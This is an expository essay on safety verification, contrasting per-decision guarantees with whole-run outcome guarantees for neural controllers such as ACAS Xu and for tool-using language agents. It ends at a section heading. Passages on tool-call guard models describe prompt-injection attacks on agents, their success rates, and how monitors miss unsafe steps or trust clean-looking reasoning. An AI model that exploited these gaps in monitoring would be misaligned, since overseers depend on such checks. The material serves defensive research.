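# Single-decision guarantees and closed-loop outcome guarantees for AI agents

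## Decisions, outcomes and the feedback loop between them

A safety guarantee for an AI agent is a statement that the agent will not produce, or will not bring about, something its designers have ruled out. A single-decision guarantee means that the output is acceptable for every input in a stated set. An outcome guarantee covers a whole run and means that no sequence of decisions and consequences ends in harm, or that the probability of harm stays below a stated figure. Engineers have worked on both for small neural networks that steer cars and aircraft. People now make the same claims about language agents, which are language models that pursue a goal by calling software tools and reading the results. In both fields, a system can keep its guarantee on every decision and still end in harm, because each decision changes the situation in which the next one is made.

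### The loop

An agent has a controller, which chooses its actions. The environment, which control engineers call the "plant", is everything that the actions affect and that the observations come from. The controller receives an observation and chooses an action, the action changes the environment, and the next observation reflects the change. Together, the controller and environment form a closed loop. A run, or trajectory, is one sequence of states, observations and actions from start to end.

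*Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Everett, Habibi et al., 2021) describes the loop for a neural network that controls a robot. At time step t, the environment is in a state xₜ, a list of numbers such as position and velocity. Sensors produce a noisy observation yₜ of the state. The network computes a command uₜ from yₜ, and the equations of motion give the next state xₜ₊₁ from xₜ, uₜ and a disturbance such as a gust of wind.

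*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) describes the state of an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s with two numbers, the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ. A neural network estimates both from a camera image, and a simple formula converts the estimates into a steering angle φ. The distance p changes at the rate v sin θ, and θ changes at the rate (v/L) tan φ, where v is the speed and L is the distance between the front and rear wheels. Steering affects the sideways position only by changing the heading, so a wrong steering angle shows up in the position some time later, when the camera already sees a different stretch of runway.

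A language agent's feedback loop runs through text. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this loop in OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model assembles a prompt from instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request such as a command to list the files in a folder. The software executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model gives a final answer. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Many of them edit files or run programs, so the model's input at step 40 depends on its actions at step 12. In the notation of *StepGuard* (2026), the agent proposes an action aₜ and receives an observation oₜ at step t, and the history Hₜ is the list of all earlier pairs of action and observation.

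### The two guarantees

Let f be the function that the controller computes, X a set of inputs and P a set of forbidden outputs. A single-decision guarantee is the statement

for every x in X, f(x) lies outside P.

The set X may contain infinitely many inputs, for example every speed between two limits. Proving such statements is called open-loop verification, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes as certifying the network in isolation from the system dynamics. For a language agent, x is the request and the whole history so far, and f(x) is the next tool call. When a language model samples its output at random, as it usually does, the statement must either hold for every call the model could produce from x or hold with a stated probability.

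An outcome guarantee needs other ingredients: a set X₀ of starting states, a set U of unsafe states and a horizon T, the number of steps that the guarantee covers. It is the statement

no run that starts in X₀ enters U at any step from 0 to T.

Everett and colleagues express this with reachable sets. R₀ is the starting set X₀, and Rₜ₊₁ contains every state that the closed loop can enter in one step from a state in Rₜ. The guarantee holds if none of the sets R₀ to R_T overlaps U. Computing these sets exactly usually takes too much computation, so verification tools compute larger sets that are certain to contain them.

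When chance plays a part, the guarantee can be weaker, requiring only that a run from the starting state enters U within T steps with probability at most ε. Baheri and Wei (2026) use this guarantee for language agents in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. In their paper, a state is unsafe if a harmful and irreversible call has already gone through, such as one that deletes a database or wires a payment.

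### A certified brake that fails

Suppose engineers have proved that a car's neural network commands full braking whenever a stationary obstacle is less than 50 m away. Here X contains every observation of such an obstacle within 50 m, and P contains every command short of full braking. The car approaches an obstacle at 30 m/s (108 km/h), and full braking slows it by 6 m/s each second.

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs v²/(2a) to stop, which here is 30²/(2·6) = 75 m. If the network starts to brake at 50 m, as the certificate permits, the speed at the obstacle is √(30² − 2·6·50) = √300, or about 17 m/s. The car crashes at more than 60 km/h, roughly two seconds after it starts to brake, even though the network's guarantee holds throughout.

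The certificate leaves out the dynamics, the rule by which distance, speed and brake command at one moment determine distance and speed at the next. Given the dynamics, we can calculate when the certificate suffices. The car stops in time below about 24.5 m/s. On a wet road that halves the braking to 3 m/s², this threshold drops to about 17 m/s, even though the network is unchanged. If the network issues a command only once a second, a car at 30 m/s may be just outside the 50 m limit at one command and 20 m from the obstacle at the next, and it then hits the obstacle at nearly 26 m/s. Making the braking distance grow with the square of the speed fixes the basic rule.

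ACAS Xu is a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One proposal compressed its large table of rules into 45 small neural networks that issue a turn advisory every second. These networks became a standard test case for verification, mostly of open-loop properties such as "if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, command a turn". In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) called such properties "sanity checks" that do not establish safety over time.

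Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, then analysed the closed loop. They generously assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Their search worked backwards from collision states and usually found a failure in under a minute. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the network's advisory turned it back into that path.

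Language agents fail in the same way in tasks that involve no physics. In an experiment from *From Refusal to Recovery*, by Pandya, Bland and colleagues, an agent had to bring a shopping cart under a budget of $50 before checkout. The cart held seven items worth $469.89, and the agent could remove at most five. In one run, the model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct removed five items and checked out at $118.98. Every removal was permitted and brought the total closer to the budget, so a filter that judged each removal by itself would have passed all five. But after the third removal, of an item that cost only $14.47, the agent could no longer meet the budget. Even the best two remaining removals would have left items costing $34.00 and $16.99 in the cart, 99 cents over the limit.

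### Proofs, probabilistic bounds and test results

People use the word "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. A proof over all cases allows no exceptions within its assumptions. Bak and Tran first tried and failed to prove ACAS Xu safe. They then restricted the system's own aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and obtained a proof covering every encounter in that range. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. But it applies to a version of the system that rounds positions, speeds and angles to a grid before they enter the network, and Bak and Tran warn that proving this version safe does not prove the original safe.

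A probabilistic bound allows some failures but limits how often they occur. Baheri and Wei compute such a bound from logged tool calls. With confidence 1 − δ in the data, the chance of an unsafe outcome within the horizon is at most ε. Here ε limits the risk in future runs, while δ is the risk that the logs were misleading. An ε of 0.01 allows up to a one-in-a-hundred chance that a run ends in harm, which may be tolerable for a misplaced file but not for a wired payment. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) also uses "guarantee" for bounds on probability and sets deterministic proof aside, so readers can't tell from the word alone whether a claim is probabilistic or deterministic.

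Tests cover only the runs that somebody tried, so a long series of good runs does not prove that harm never occurs, although a single bad run refutes that claim. Bak and Tran simulated random encounters between two aircraft, in batches of 1.5 million, for a system already known to be unsafe. When both aircraft flew at the same altitude, a batch contained about 17 collisions on average. When their altitudes converged during the encounter, the average over a hundred batches was 0.07, so at least 93 of those batches contained no collision. In the few collisions that the converging-altitude simulations did find, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 343 feet per second, whereas the systematic search had found a collision in which it flew at 964 feet per second.

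Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* distinguishes three aims of testing: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Estimating that probability requires a model of how often each disturbance occurs in use. Without such a model, a pass rate describes little beyond the test set.

### Small neural controllers and language agents

The controllers in the verification literature are often very small. Julian and Kochenderfer built an altitude-based collision avoidance system from nine networks, each with three numerical inputs, five hidden layers of 25 units and nine possible outputs. Short equations update altitude, vertical speed and time to conflict each second, and fixed limits bound each aircraft's acceleration. A verifier can use the network weights, equations and limits to compute how the whole system may evolve, without any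 further information about how it behaves.

A language agent offers much less structure on which to base a proof. Its input is a transcript that grows with every call, which Baheri and Wei treat as unbounded. Its actions are open-ended too, since a tool that runs shell commands can start any program on the machine. Bolin notes that outside servers can change the list of tools mid-conversation, and that the sandbox around Codex's own shell tool does not cover tools from other providers. Nobody has equations for what a website, a code repository or a human correspondent will send back. Operators also replace the model every few months, so a proof about one model soon becomes obsolete.

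General-purpose tools also limit what can be verified in principle. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs a harmless program and, if that program finishes, starts a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the harmless program finishes. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it finishes (the halting problem), so no algorithm can decide for every such agent whether it is safe. If the context, the values and the running time have fixed limits, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems of that kind. The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every agent, but a proof about a particular agent is still possible, especially if the agent has a short list of tools whose effects its designers know.

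The contrast between the two fields is only partial. No equation converts an aircraft's position into a camera image, so ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues use a second neural network to generate runway images from p and θ, and their result depends on how well that network imitates the real camera. Language agents are easier to handle in one respect. Baheri and Wei assume that the agent can always halt and hand over to a human without harm, which is reasonable for much office work. A car moving at 30 m/s cannot safely do the same, and Pandya and colleagues point out that an agent can cause an accident by refusing to steer.

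### Questions to put to a claimed guarantee

A formal verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). A reader can divide a claimed guarantee into similar parts.

Guarantees differ in the property they cover. "The network commands a turn" and "the aircraft never come within 500 feet of each other at the same altitude" are both precise, but only the second describes an outcome. For a shopping agent, Pandya and colleagues define failure as a bank balance below the user's monthly cost of living, a definition that does not include the wording of the agent's messages.

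A guarantee applies only to the inputs and starting states it includes. The proof for ACAS Xu covers speeds starting at 1,000 feet per second, so the collision at 964 feet per second falls just outside it. For a language agent, the scope depends on which requests the guarantee covers and whether it also covers text that strangers have placed on the web pages the agent reads.

A guarantee proved over a finite horizon does not cover what happens afterward. One of Bak and Tran's collisions takes 159 seconds to develop, so a one-minute analysis from the same starting point would have found no collision. *Vancomycert* (2026), a study of automated drug delivery, notes that proofs by reachable sets usually stop at a finite horizon because approximation errors compound from step to step. For language agents, the horizon is usually measured in tool calls, so a bound for 20 calls does not cover a run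 of 200.

Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the relevant variables for a car in rush-hour traffic, let alone model every behaviour. Any guarantee on outcomes therefore rests on a simplified environment, and anyone who offers one should state the simplification. Baheri and Wei state that their bound requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way whichever model took it, so the bound would not cover a website that recognises a particular agent and serves it a different page.

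## Certifying a single decision, and what that leaves open

To prove a single-decision guarantee, a verifier needs only the controller, a set of inputs and a rule about outputs. It doesn't need a model of the environment, and for a small neural network it can often finish the proof within seconds. For a language model, researchers can so far bound the probability that one short response breaks a rule, or train a second model to classify each proposed tool call. None of these results guarantees what happens over a whole run. For example, the ACAS Xu networks satisfy most of the single-decision properties that researchers wrote for them, but they still steer aircraft into collisions.

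### Bounding the output of a small network

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a simple nonlinear function. In verification work this function is usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Computing the output for one input is easy, but a verifier must cover every input in a set X, which usually contains infinitely many.

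Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, treats this as the optimisation problem of finding the worst output that any input in X can produce. If that output obeys the rule, so does every other output from X. For ReLU networks a solver can find the exact answer, but the problem is NP-complete and exact solvers are often too slow for networks of a reasonable size. Most methods therefore compute a bound that the worst case cannot exceed, then try to tighten it.

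Take a network with one input x between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons and one output y:

h₁ = ReLU(x + 1), h₂ = ReLU(2x), y = h₁ − h₂.

Suppose the rule is that y must stay below 1.2. The rule holds because y peaks at 1 when x = 0 and falls off on both sides. In a network with thousands of neurons, nobody can find the peak by inspection, so we need a method that works layer by layer.

Interval bound propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, layer by layer. Here x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, so h₁ lies between 0 and 3. 2x lies between −4 and 4, so h₂ lies between 0 and 4. The output is then at most 3 − 0 = 3. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the rule, because the method treats the two ranges as independent even though both neurons receive the same x. It combines h₁ = 3, which requires x = 2, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be zero or negative.

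Linear relaxation keeps that information. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, and straight lines in x can be added and subtracted without losing track of x. Between −1 and 3, ReLU lies below the line that joins its endpoints, which gives h₁ ≤ 0.75(x + 2). From below, h₂ ≥ 2ax for any a between 0 and 1. Together these give

y ≤ 1.5 + (0.75 − 2a)x.

With a = 0 the bound is again 3, at x = 2, but with a = 0.375 the x term vanishes and the bound drops to 1.5. CROWN, one of the methods Everett explains, builds such lines through all the layers of a network.

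Even 1.5 is above 1.2, so the verifier has to split the problem into cases, a procedure called branch and bound. The natural place to split is x = 0, where the second neuron switches on. If x ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and h₁ is at most 1, so y ≤ 1. If x ≥ 0, both neurons are on and y = (x + 1) − 2x = 1 − x, which is at most 1. Since y is below 1.2 in both cases, the rule holds for every x in the range.

If the rule were that y stays below 0.9, no amount of splitting would prove it. A verifier would eventually try an input near x = 0 and report it as a counterexample. If a verifier runs out of time before finding a proof or a counterexample, it returns "unknown", meaning the rule may or may not hold.

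Splitting n neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ cases to check, though a neuron needs splitting only if its input can be both positive and negative over X. A wider input set means more neurons need splitting, and the straight lines also fit less closely over a wider range. Everett therefore describes methods that cut the input set into smaller boxes. Some of them first run the network on random inputs, then stop refining a box once its bound lies within the range of outputs already observed, since refining it further cannot shrink the overall result.

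### What current verifiers can handle

An annual competition measures progress on this problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,618 problems, each with a network, an input set, an output rule and a time limit. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines branch and bound with linear relaxation on a graphics processor and tunes the slopes of the lines (the a in the example) by gradient ascent.

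Vibecheck came second, deciding 3,108 problems. Its developers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write it over two months. The competition has also grown, from 25 sets of problems in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 30 a year later.

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 properties tested on it, each of which concerned small changes to an image, affecting anywhere from one to all 150,528 of its input values. But the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers, which share their basic architecture with language models but have only two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Another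 tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200. The best tool decided 38 of a further 60 problems, which were selected partly for difficulty and came from image classifiers that researchers had trained to be easy to certify.

Whether a tool can verify a network also depends on how the network is written. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same function but has more neurons that need splitting. Several tools that can handle the original networks fail on some of the rewritten ones.

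A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, and eight of the 13 tools had at least one answer counted as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. To catch such errors, the organisers include problems with known answers and others with hidden counterexamples. Many verification algorithms also assume exact real-number arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations, so a result very close to the boundary can change with the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues have a longer-term goal of requiring each tool to output its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

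Single-decision proofs can be parts of a closed-loop proof. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replaced the controller of their taxiing aircraft with linear formulas, one for each small region of positions and headings. To justify this, they had to show that the network's output stays within a stated margin of the formula throughout each region, which is a single-decision guarantee. In 2024 they found that existing tools struggled with such queries, but in the 2026 competition nine tools decided all 60 problems of this kind.

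### Bounding what a language model will write

One competition problem set, safeNLP, applies these methods to text. A language model converts a sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the list, for example as a question about whether the user is talking to a robot. The researchers generated misspellings and paraphrases of each sentence, drew the smallest box around the resulting points and asked whether the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Two tools decided all 1,080 cases. The property held in 418 and failed in 662. Even where it holds, the proof covers only the box, and a new paraphrase may land outside it. The tools also do not verify the language model that produces the numbers.

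The output of the language model itself poses a different problem. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it usually draws each one at random from a probability distribution. Almost any response has some chance of appearing, so the useful question is how likely the model is to break a rule. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, compute lower and upper bounds on that probability for a given prompt. The probability of a complete response s is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, written μ(s). Their target is

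P = the sum of μ(s) over all complete responses s that obey the rule.

A separate program, called an oracle, checks whether a response obeys the rule. Nobody can list all the possible responses, so BEAVER searches them as a tree, starting with the most probable branches.

Suppose an agent must name a tool, and the rule forbids "delete". The first run of the model gives "list" a probability of 0.7 and "delete" 0.2, with the remaining 0.1 spread over other tokens. BEAVER runs the model again on the most likely unfinished text, "list", and finds that the response ends there with probability 0.9. The complete response "list" has probability 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, and the oracle accepts it, so P is at least 0.63. BEAVER then runs the model on "delete" and finds that the response ends there with probability 0.95. The complete response "delete" has probability 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, and the oracle rejects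 it, so P is at most 1 − 0.19 = 0.81. The gap of 0.18 between the bounds is the probability of text that BEAVER has not yet explored, and it shrinks as the search continues. Both bounds are valid whenever the search stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that this order of exploration takes the least computation to resolve every response above a chosen probability. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts per task that wrapped ordinary benchmark requests in adversarial instructions. They called a prompt safe if the model obeys the rule with probability at least 0.9, and risky otherwise. For Llama-3.3-70B on a toxicity task, BEAVER certified 279 prompts as risky and one as safe, and left 20 undecided. With the same amount of computation, a method that samples responses and adds up their probabilities certified only 34 as risky, because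 a repeated sample takes as much computation as a new one and adds no information. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

These probability bounds are proven, but they are loose and limited in scope. On the insecure-code task, between 120 and 161 of the 300 prompts remained unresolved, depending on the model. On the toxicity task, the average gap between the lower and upper bounds was more than 0.2 for every model, far too wide to show that a harmful call has a probability below one in a thousand. Responses were at most 32 tokens long, and the computation required grows quickly with length. The method also requires the model's token probabilities, so outsiders cannot apply it to a model they reach only through an online service. The bounds also depend on the oracle's accuracy. If the toxicity classifier misses an insult, BEAVER counts it as acceptable.

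For an agent, the restriction to one prompt matters most. BEAVER covers one prompt and all the outputs that may follow it, whereas a verifier for a small network covers a whole set of inputs. An agent's prompt includes its history, so each tool result creates a new prompt that requires a new calculation. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their results to a distribution of prompts by sampling from it at random. On a task about leaking email addresses, they found with 95% confidence that, for each of the five models, at least 42% of the prompts in their adversarial distribution were risky. That figure describes the distribution they built, but an agent's own actions change which prompts it will see next.

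Many agents also write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is too long for every possible version to be enumerated. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 pieces of reasoning for each of ten prompts per task and bounded only the answer that followed each one. On the coding task, when the reasoning contained a draft with no detected security flaw, BEAVER still certified the answer as risky in 22% of cases for one model and 49% for another. In those cases, someone who approved the action after reading the reasoning would have missed the problem.

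### Classifying a proposed tool call

Developers who need to check every tool call today mostly use another language model. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained one called TS-Guard. Before a call executes, TS-Guard receives the user's request, the history, and the proposed call. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call stems from an attack hidden in a tool's output or elsewhere, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe.

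Mou and colleagues tested it on individual steps from three collections of agent runs. AgentHarm contains harmful requests from users. ASB and AgentDojo include prompt injections, which are instructions an attacker plants in text the agent reads. The table counts controversial steps as unsafe. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy, recall (the share of unsafe steps the guard flags) and size of each test set.

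| Steps from | Accuracy | Recall | Unsafe steps missed | Safe steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 84.8% | 97.0% | 16 of 525 | 95 of 206 |
| ASB | 95.0% | 93.9% | 156 of 2,537 | 107 of 2,700 |
| AgentDojo | 91.7% | 89.5% | 37 of 352 | 64 of 868 |

A guard that misses fewer unsafe steps tends to flag more safe ones. GPT-4o, given the same task, caught every unsafe step from AgentDojo, but its accuracy was only 55.7% because it also flagged most of the safe steps. TS-Guard does much better on AgentDojo, but it still flags nearly half of the safe steps from AgentHarm.

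*StepGuard* describes a newer guard with 4 billion parameters. Its developers generated training runs in matched groups that are identical up to one step and then continue with either a safe or an unsafe action. They also added harmless runs that use the same tools, so that the guard could not learn to judge a step by the tool's name alone. The guard correctly classified 95.7% of steps from AgentDojo and 73.8% of steps from AgentHarm, an average of 84.8%. In the same comparison, TS-Guard averaged 84.0% and GPT-5.4 averaged 81.3%. On the AgentHarm steps, however, all three scored below the older LlamaGuard3, which was built to moderate chat messages and reached 82.2%.

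Such guards prevent many attacks. With GPT-4o as the agent, attackers achieved their goal in 56.2% of AgentDojo cases without a guard and in 1.2% when TS-Guard gave the agent feedback before each flagged call. On ASB's indirect injections, the rate fell from 80.0% to 6.2%. The StepGuard model reduced the average attack success rate on two test suites by 77.3%, but it also lowered the task completion rate by 2.8 percentage points.

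These figures are averages over test steps that the researchers collected, not guarantees that hold for every input in a set. An attacker can look for inputs unlike those steps and keep trying until one gets through. Annotators or another model assigned the labels used to judge correctness, and the "controversial" category shows that even these labels have no sharp boundary. Today's verifiers can't prove the guard itself correct, because the StepGuard model is about 29 times the size of the largest network in VNN-COMP 2026 and nobody has a formal description of all the transcripts that should count as unsafe.

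A correct verdict may also fail to change the agent's behaviour. Mou and colleagues add the guard's feedback to the agent's prompt, but note that agents sometimes don't fully take it into account. Blocking the call avoids this. However, in their AgentDojo tests, a system that stopped the whole task when it detected an attack reduced GPT-4o's completion of legitimate tasks from 26.9% to 20.8%, while feedback raised it to 42.8%.

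Even a guard that made no errors would be limited in what it checks. To reject the fatal third removal in the shopping-cart experiment, it would have to compute which carts were still possible after the two remaining removals.

### Proved properties and collisions in ACAS Xu

The same gap appears in a system where researchers can calculate everything. The 45 ACAS Xu networks come from an early research prototype, not the fielded collision avoidance system, so their failures are not evidence about the fielded system. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the system's own aircraft, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It scores five possible advisories: no turn, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second. The system picks a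 network based on the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude (nine possible values).

Researchers wrote ten single-decision properties for these networks, including the one that requires a turn if the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, which makes 186 verification problems. The first attempts took between seconds and days per problem, and some never finished. In VNN-COMP 2026, three tools solved all 186 within the 116-second limit per problem, and the winner needed about two seconds for many of them. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47.

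Bak and Tran asked whether the aircraft collide, counting a collision whenever the two are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. Under their ideal assumptions, only the advice can go wrong.

Their search starts from collisions and works back in time. They place the intruder at a fixed point, flying east, and divide all possible collision states into small cells. The first grid used steps of 500 feet in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. With five previous advisories and two altitude cases, equal throughout or converging, the grid had 1,267,200 cells.

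For each cell, the search calculates where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. This calculation is exact because motion during one second of a steady turn follows linear equations that can be solved backward. But the aircraft would have flown that way only if the network had issued the matching advisory. The search therefore rounds each candidate state to the grid, runs the network on it and discards the state if the network gives a different advisory. It then goes back another second from the remaining states.

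The search ends if no states remain, which means that no encounter leads to that cell. It also ends if it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart. The system is not yet active at that distance, so the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision. Bak and Tran then replay the path with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft miss each other, Bak and Tran refine the grid and search again. They prove that repeated refinement must eventually either show that the rounded system is safe or find a collision in the original one.

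The first grid was already fine enough to find collisions that the replays confirmed. In one encounter, the network commanded a turn as soon as the intruder came within range, which is the kind of response the single-decision properties require. The system's own aircraft was flying slowly, and the two aircraft still collided.

The more worrying encounter is the one in which an advisory turned the aircraft back into the path of an intruder approaching from behind, because there would have been no collision without the system. A turn is one of the five normal advisories, and it is the right one in many other states. A rule that classified it as wrong here would have to refer to the positions of both aircraft many seconds later. Developers often judge such systems by comparing the number of near collisions in simulations with and without the system. Bak and Tran point out that a system can do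 well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

In a third encounter, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the angle to the intruder passed from −180 to +180 degrees, which may explain the switch. These are the same direction, but they lie at opposite ends of the network's input range. Proofs about small input sets could easily miss this problem. A proof that the advisory stays constant for small changes around −180 degrees would not cover +180 degrees, although the aircraft can move from one to the other within a second.

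Most of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the aircraft to high speeds in the proof that succeeded. That proof used a finer grid of 250 feet and 50 feet per second. It covers only the rounded system, but a developer could build the rounding step into the product so that the aircraft flies with exactly the system the proof describes. This usually reduces performance slightly.

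The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 feet per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks. The forbidden zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it undetected. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the method to continuous time, but the published proof does not include this.

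Collisions are rare in random tests of the same system. Bak and Tran's simulations averaged about one collision in 88,000 encounters at equal altitude and one in 21 million with converging altitudes. In the equal-altitude collisions, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second, even over 150 million simulations, but the backward search found a collision at 882 feet per second. An earlier evaluation of the design, which included sensor errors, estimated the probability of a near collision at about one in 10,000, but its results could not show whether the errors or the advisories were the cause.

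Bak and Tran run the networks only on rounded states and never bound their output over a continuous set of inputs, so the method works for networks of any size and with any type of layer. It does require a controller with only a few numerical inputs and equations of motion that can be solved backward. To apply it to a language agent, someone would have to start from a bad outcome, such as a deleted database, and list every transcript, web page and reply from a colleague that could have come one step before it.

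## Computing the states a neural controller can reach

The search that found ACAS Xu's collisions ran the networks on one grid point at a time. Most tools for verifying neural controllers instead work with whole sets of states, using forward reachability analysis. They start from the set of initial states, compute the set reachable at each step up to the horizon, and check each set for unsafe states.

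The computed sets are hard to keep small. Each one is an over-approximation, usually larger than the true reachable set, and any excess at one step becomes part of the input to the next. If the excess grows too fast, the sets include unsafe states that no run could enter, and the analysis cannot prove the system safe.

### One control period at a time

ARCH-COMP is an annual competition for tools that verify closed-loop systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a test problem in which a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the acceleration of a car following another. The state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of each car. At the start, the lead car is 79 to 100 m ahead and travels at 32 to 32.2 m/s, while the following car travels at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The lead car then receives a command to brake at 2 m/s². For the next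 5 seconds, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the following car covers in 1.4 seconds.

The network reads the state every 0.1 seconds and holds its command fixed until the next reading, a scheme called sample-and-hold. A verifier therefore works through 50 control periods. It starts each period with a set of possible states, which in the first period is the starting set. It bounds the network's output over that set, using methods such as linear relaxation. It then applies the equations of motion over 0.1 seconds to all states in the set and all commands within the bounds, which gives the set of possible states at the end of the period.

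The cars could also come too close between two readings, so the verifier computes a second set for each period, covering every moment within it. The union of these sets over all 50 periods is the reachable tube. If the tube contains no state in which the gap is too small, the proof is complete. For problems that also require the system to reach a goal, the set at some time must lie entirely inside the goal.

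The first computed set is the starting set itself, so it contains every possible initial state. If the set at step k contains every state the system can be in at that step, then applying the dynamics to the whole set yields every possible next state, and enlarging the result cannot remove any of them. By induction, the computed set at every step contains all the states the system can be in at that step.

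When a computed set overlaps the unsafe states, the verifier returns "unknown", as it does for a single network, because the overlap may contain only states the system cannot reach. To find actual violations, CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich, simulates random runs before it attempts a proof. If a run breaks the rule, CORA recomputes it with guaranteed error bounds, because an ordinary simulation contains small numerical errors.

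### Why bounds on decisions cannot simply be chained

Such a tool can go wrong if it uses the obvious method, which is to compute the range of possible commands and the range of possible states separately and then combine them. In a simple example, the state is a single number x, the next state is x′ = x + u, and the controller chooses u = −0.5x. Then x′ = 0.5x, so the state halves at every step. If x starts between −1 and 1, it is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps.

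An analysis can instead bound the command separately from the state. If x lies between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so the analysis bounds x + u between −1.5 and 1.5. Each step multiplies the interval by 1.5, and after ten steps it reaches from about −58 to 58. If every state above 2 were unsafe, the analysis would fail to prove safety at the second step, although the true state never leaves the starting interval.

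Each bound in this calculation is correct. The error comes from combining x = 1 with u = 0.5, a command that the controller gives only when x = −1. Interval bound propagation likewise combines values inside a network that cannot occur together. In a closed loop the error compounds, because each step starts from the inflated interval that the previous step produced.

The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes early tools that computed bounds on a network's output and passed them to a separate program that handled the equations of motion. These tools often had large over-approximation errors. Everett and colleagues explain that bounding the commands first is so imprecise because it treats both extreme commands as possible in every state, which is almost never true of a real controller.

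Their remedy is to keep the command as a function of the state. Linear relaxation already provides this, in the form of two straight lines in x. Suppose the lines for a network that roughly computes −0.5x are

−0.5x − 0.1 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.1.

Adding x to all three parts gives

0.5x − 0.1 ≤ x′ ≤ 0.5x + 0.1.

An interval that reaches r on either side of zero now becomes one that reaches 0.5r + 0.1. Starting from 1, r falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and eventually approaches 0.2. If we instead use the same two lines only to find the range of u, and then add that range to the range of x, r grows to 69 after ten steps. Both calculations use the same bounds on the network, but the second ignores how u depends on x.

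With several state variables, the verifier must choose between the lines for each variable. A variable's upper limit comes from the upper line if a larger command increases the variable, and from the lower line if a larger command decreases it. If the equations of motion are linear, a computer can then calculate each limit quickly from a formula. Everett and colleagues combined this method with splitting the starting set. Their sets had a fifth of the excess of those from an earlier method and took 1/150 of the computing time. They also applied the method to a system with 270 state variables.

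The link can also get lost between steps. *Closing the Loop* distinguishes concrete from symbolic reachability. Concrete reachability reduces the result of each step to a separate range for each state variable and starts the next step from those ranges, which discards all relations between the variables and with earlier steps. Symbolic reachability keeps these relations by expressing the state at step t through linear bounds in the original starting state and the disturbances. Symbolic steps take more computation, so CLIPPER, the paper's tool, uses concrete steps by default and switches to symbolic ones where a check fails.

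### Choosing the shape of the sets

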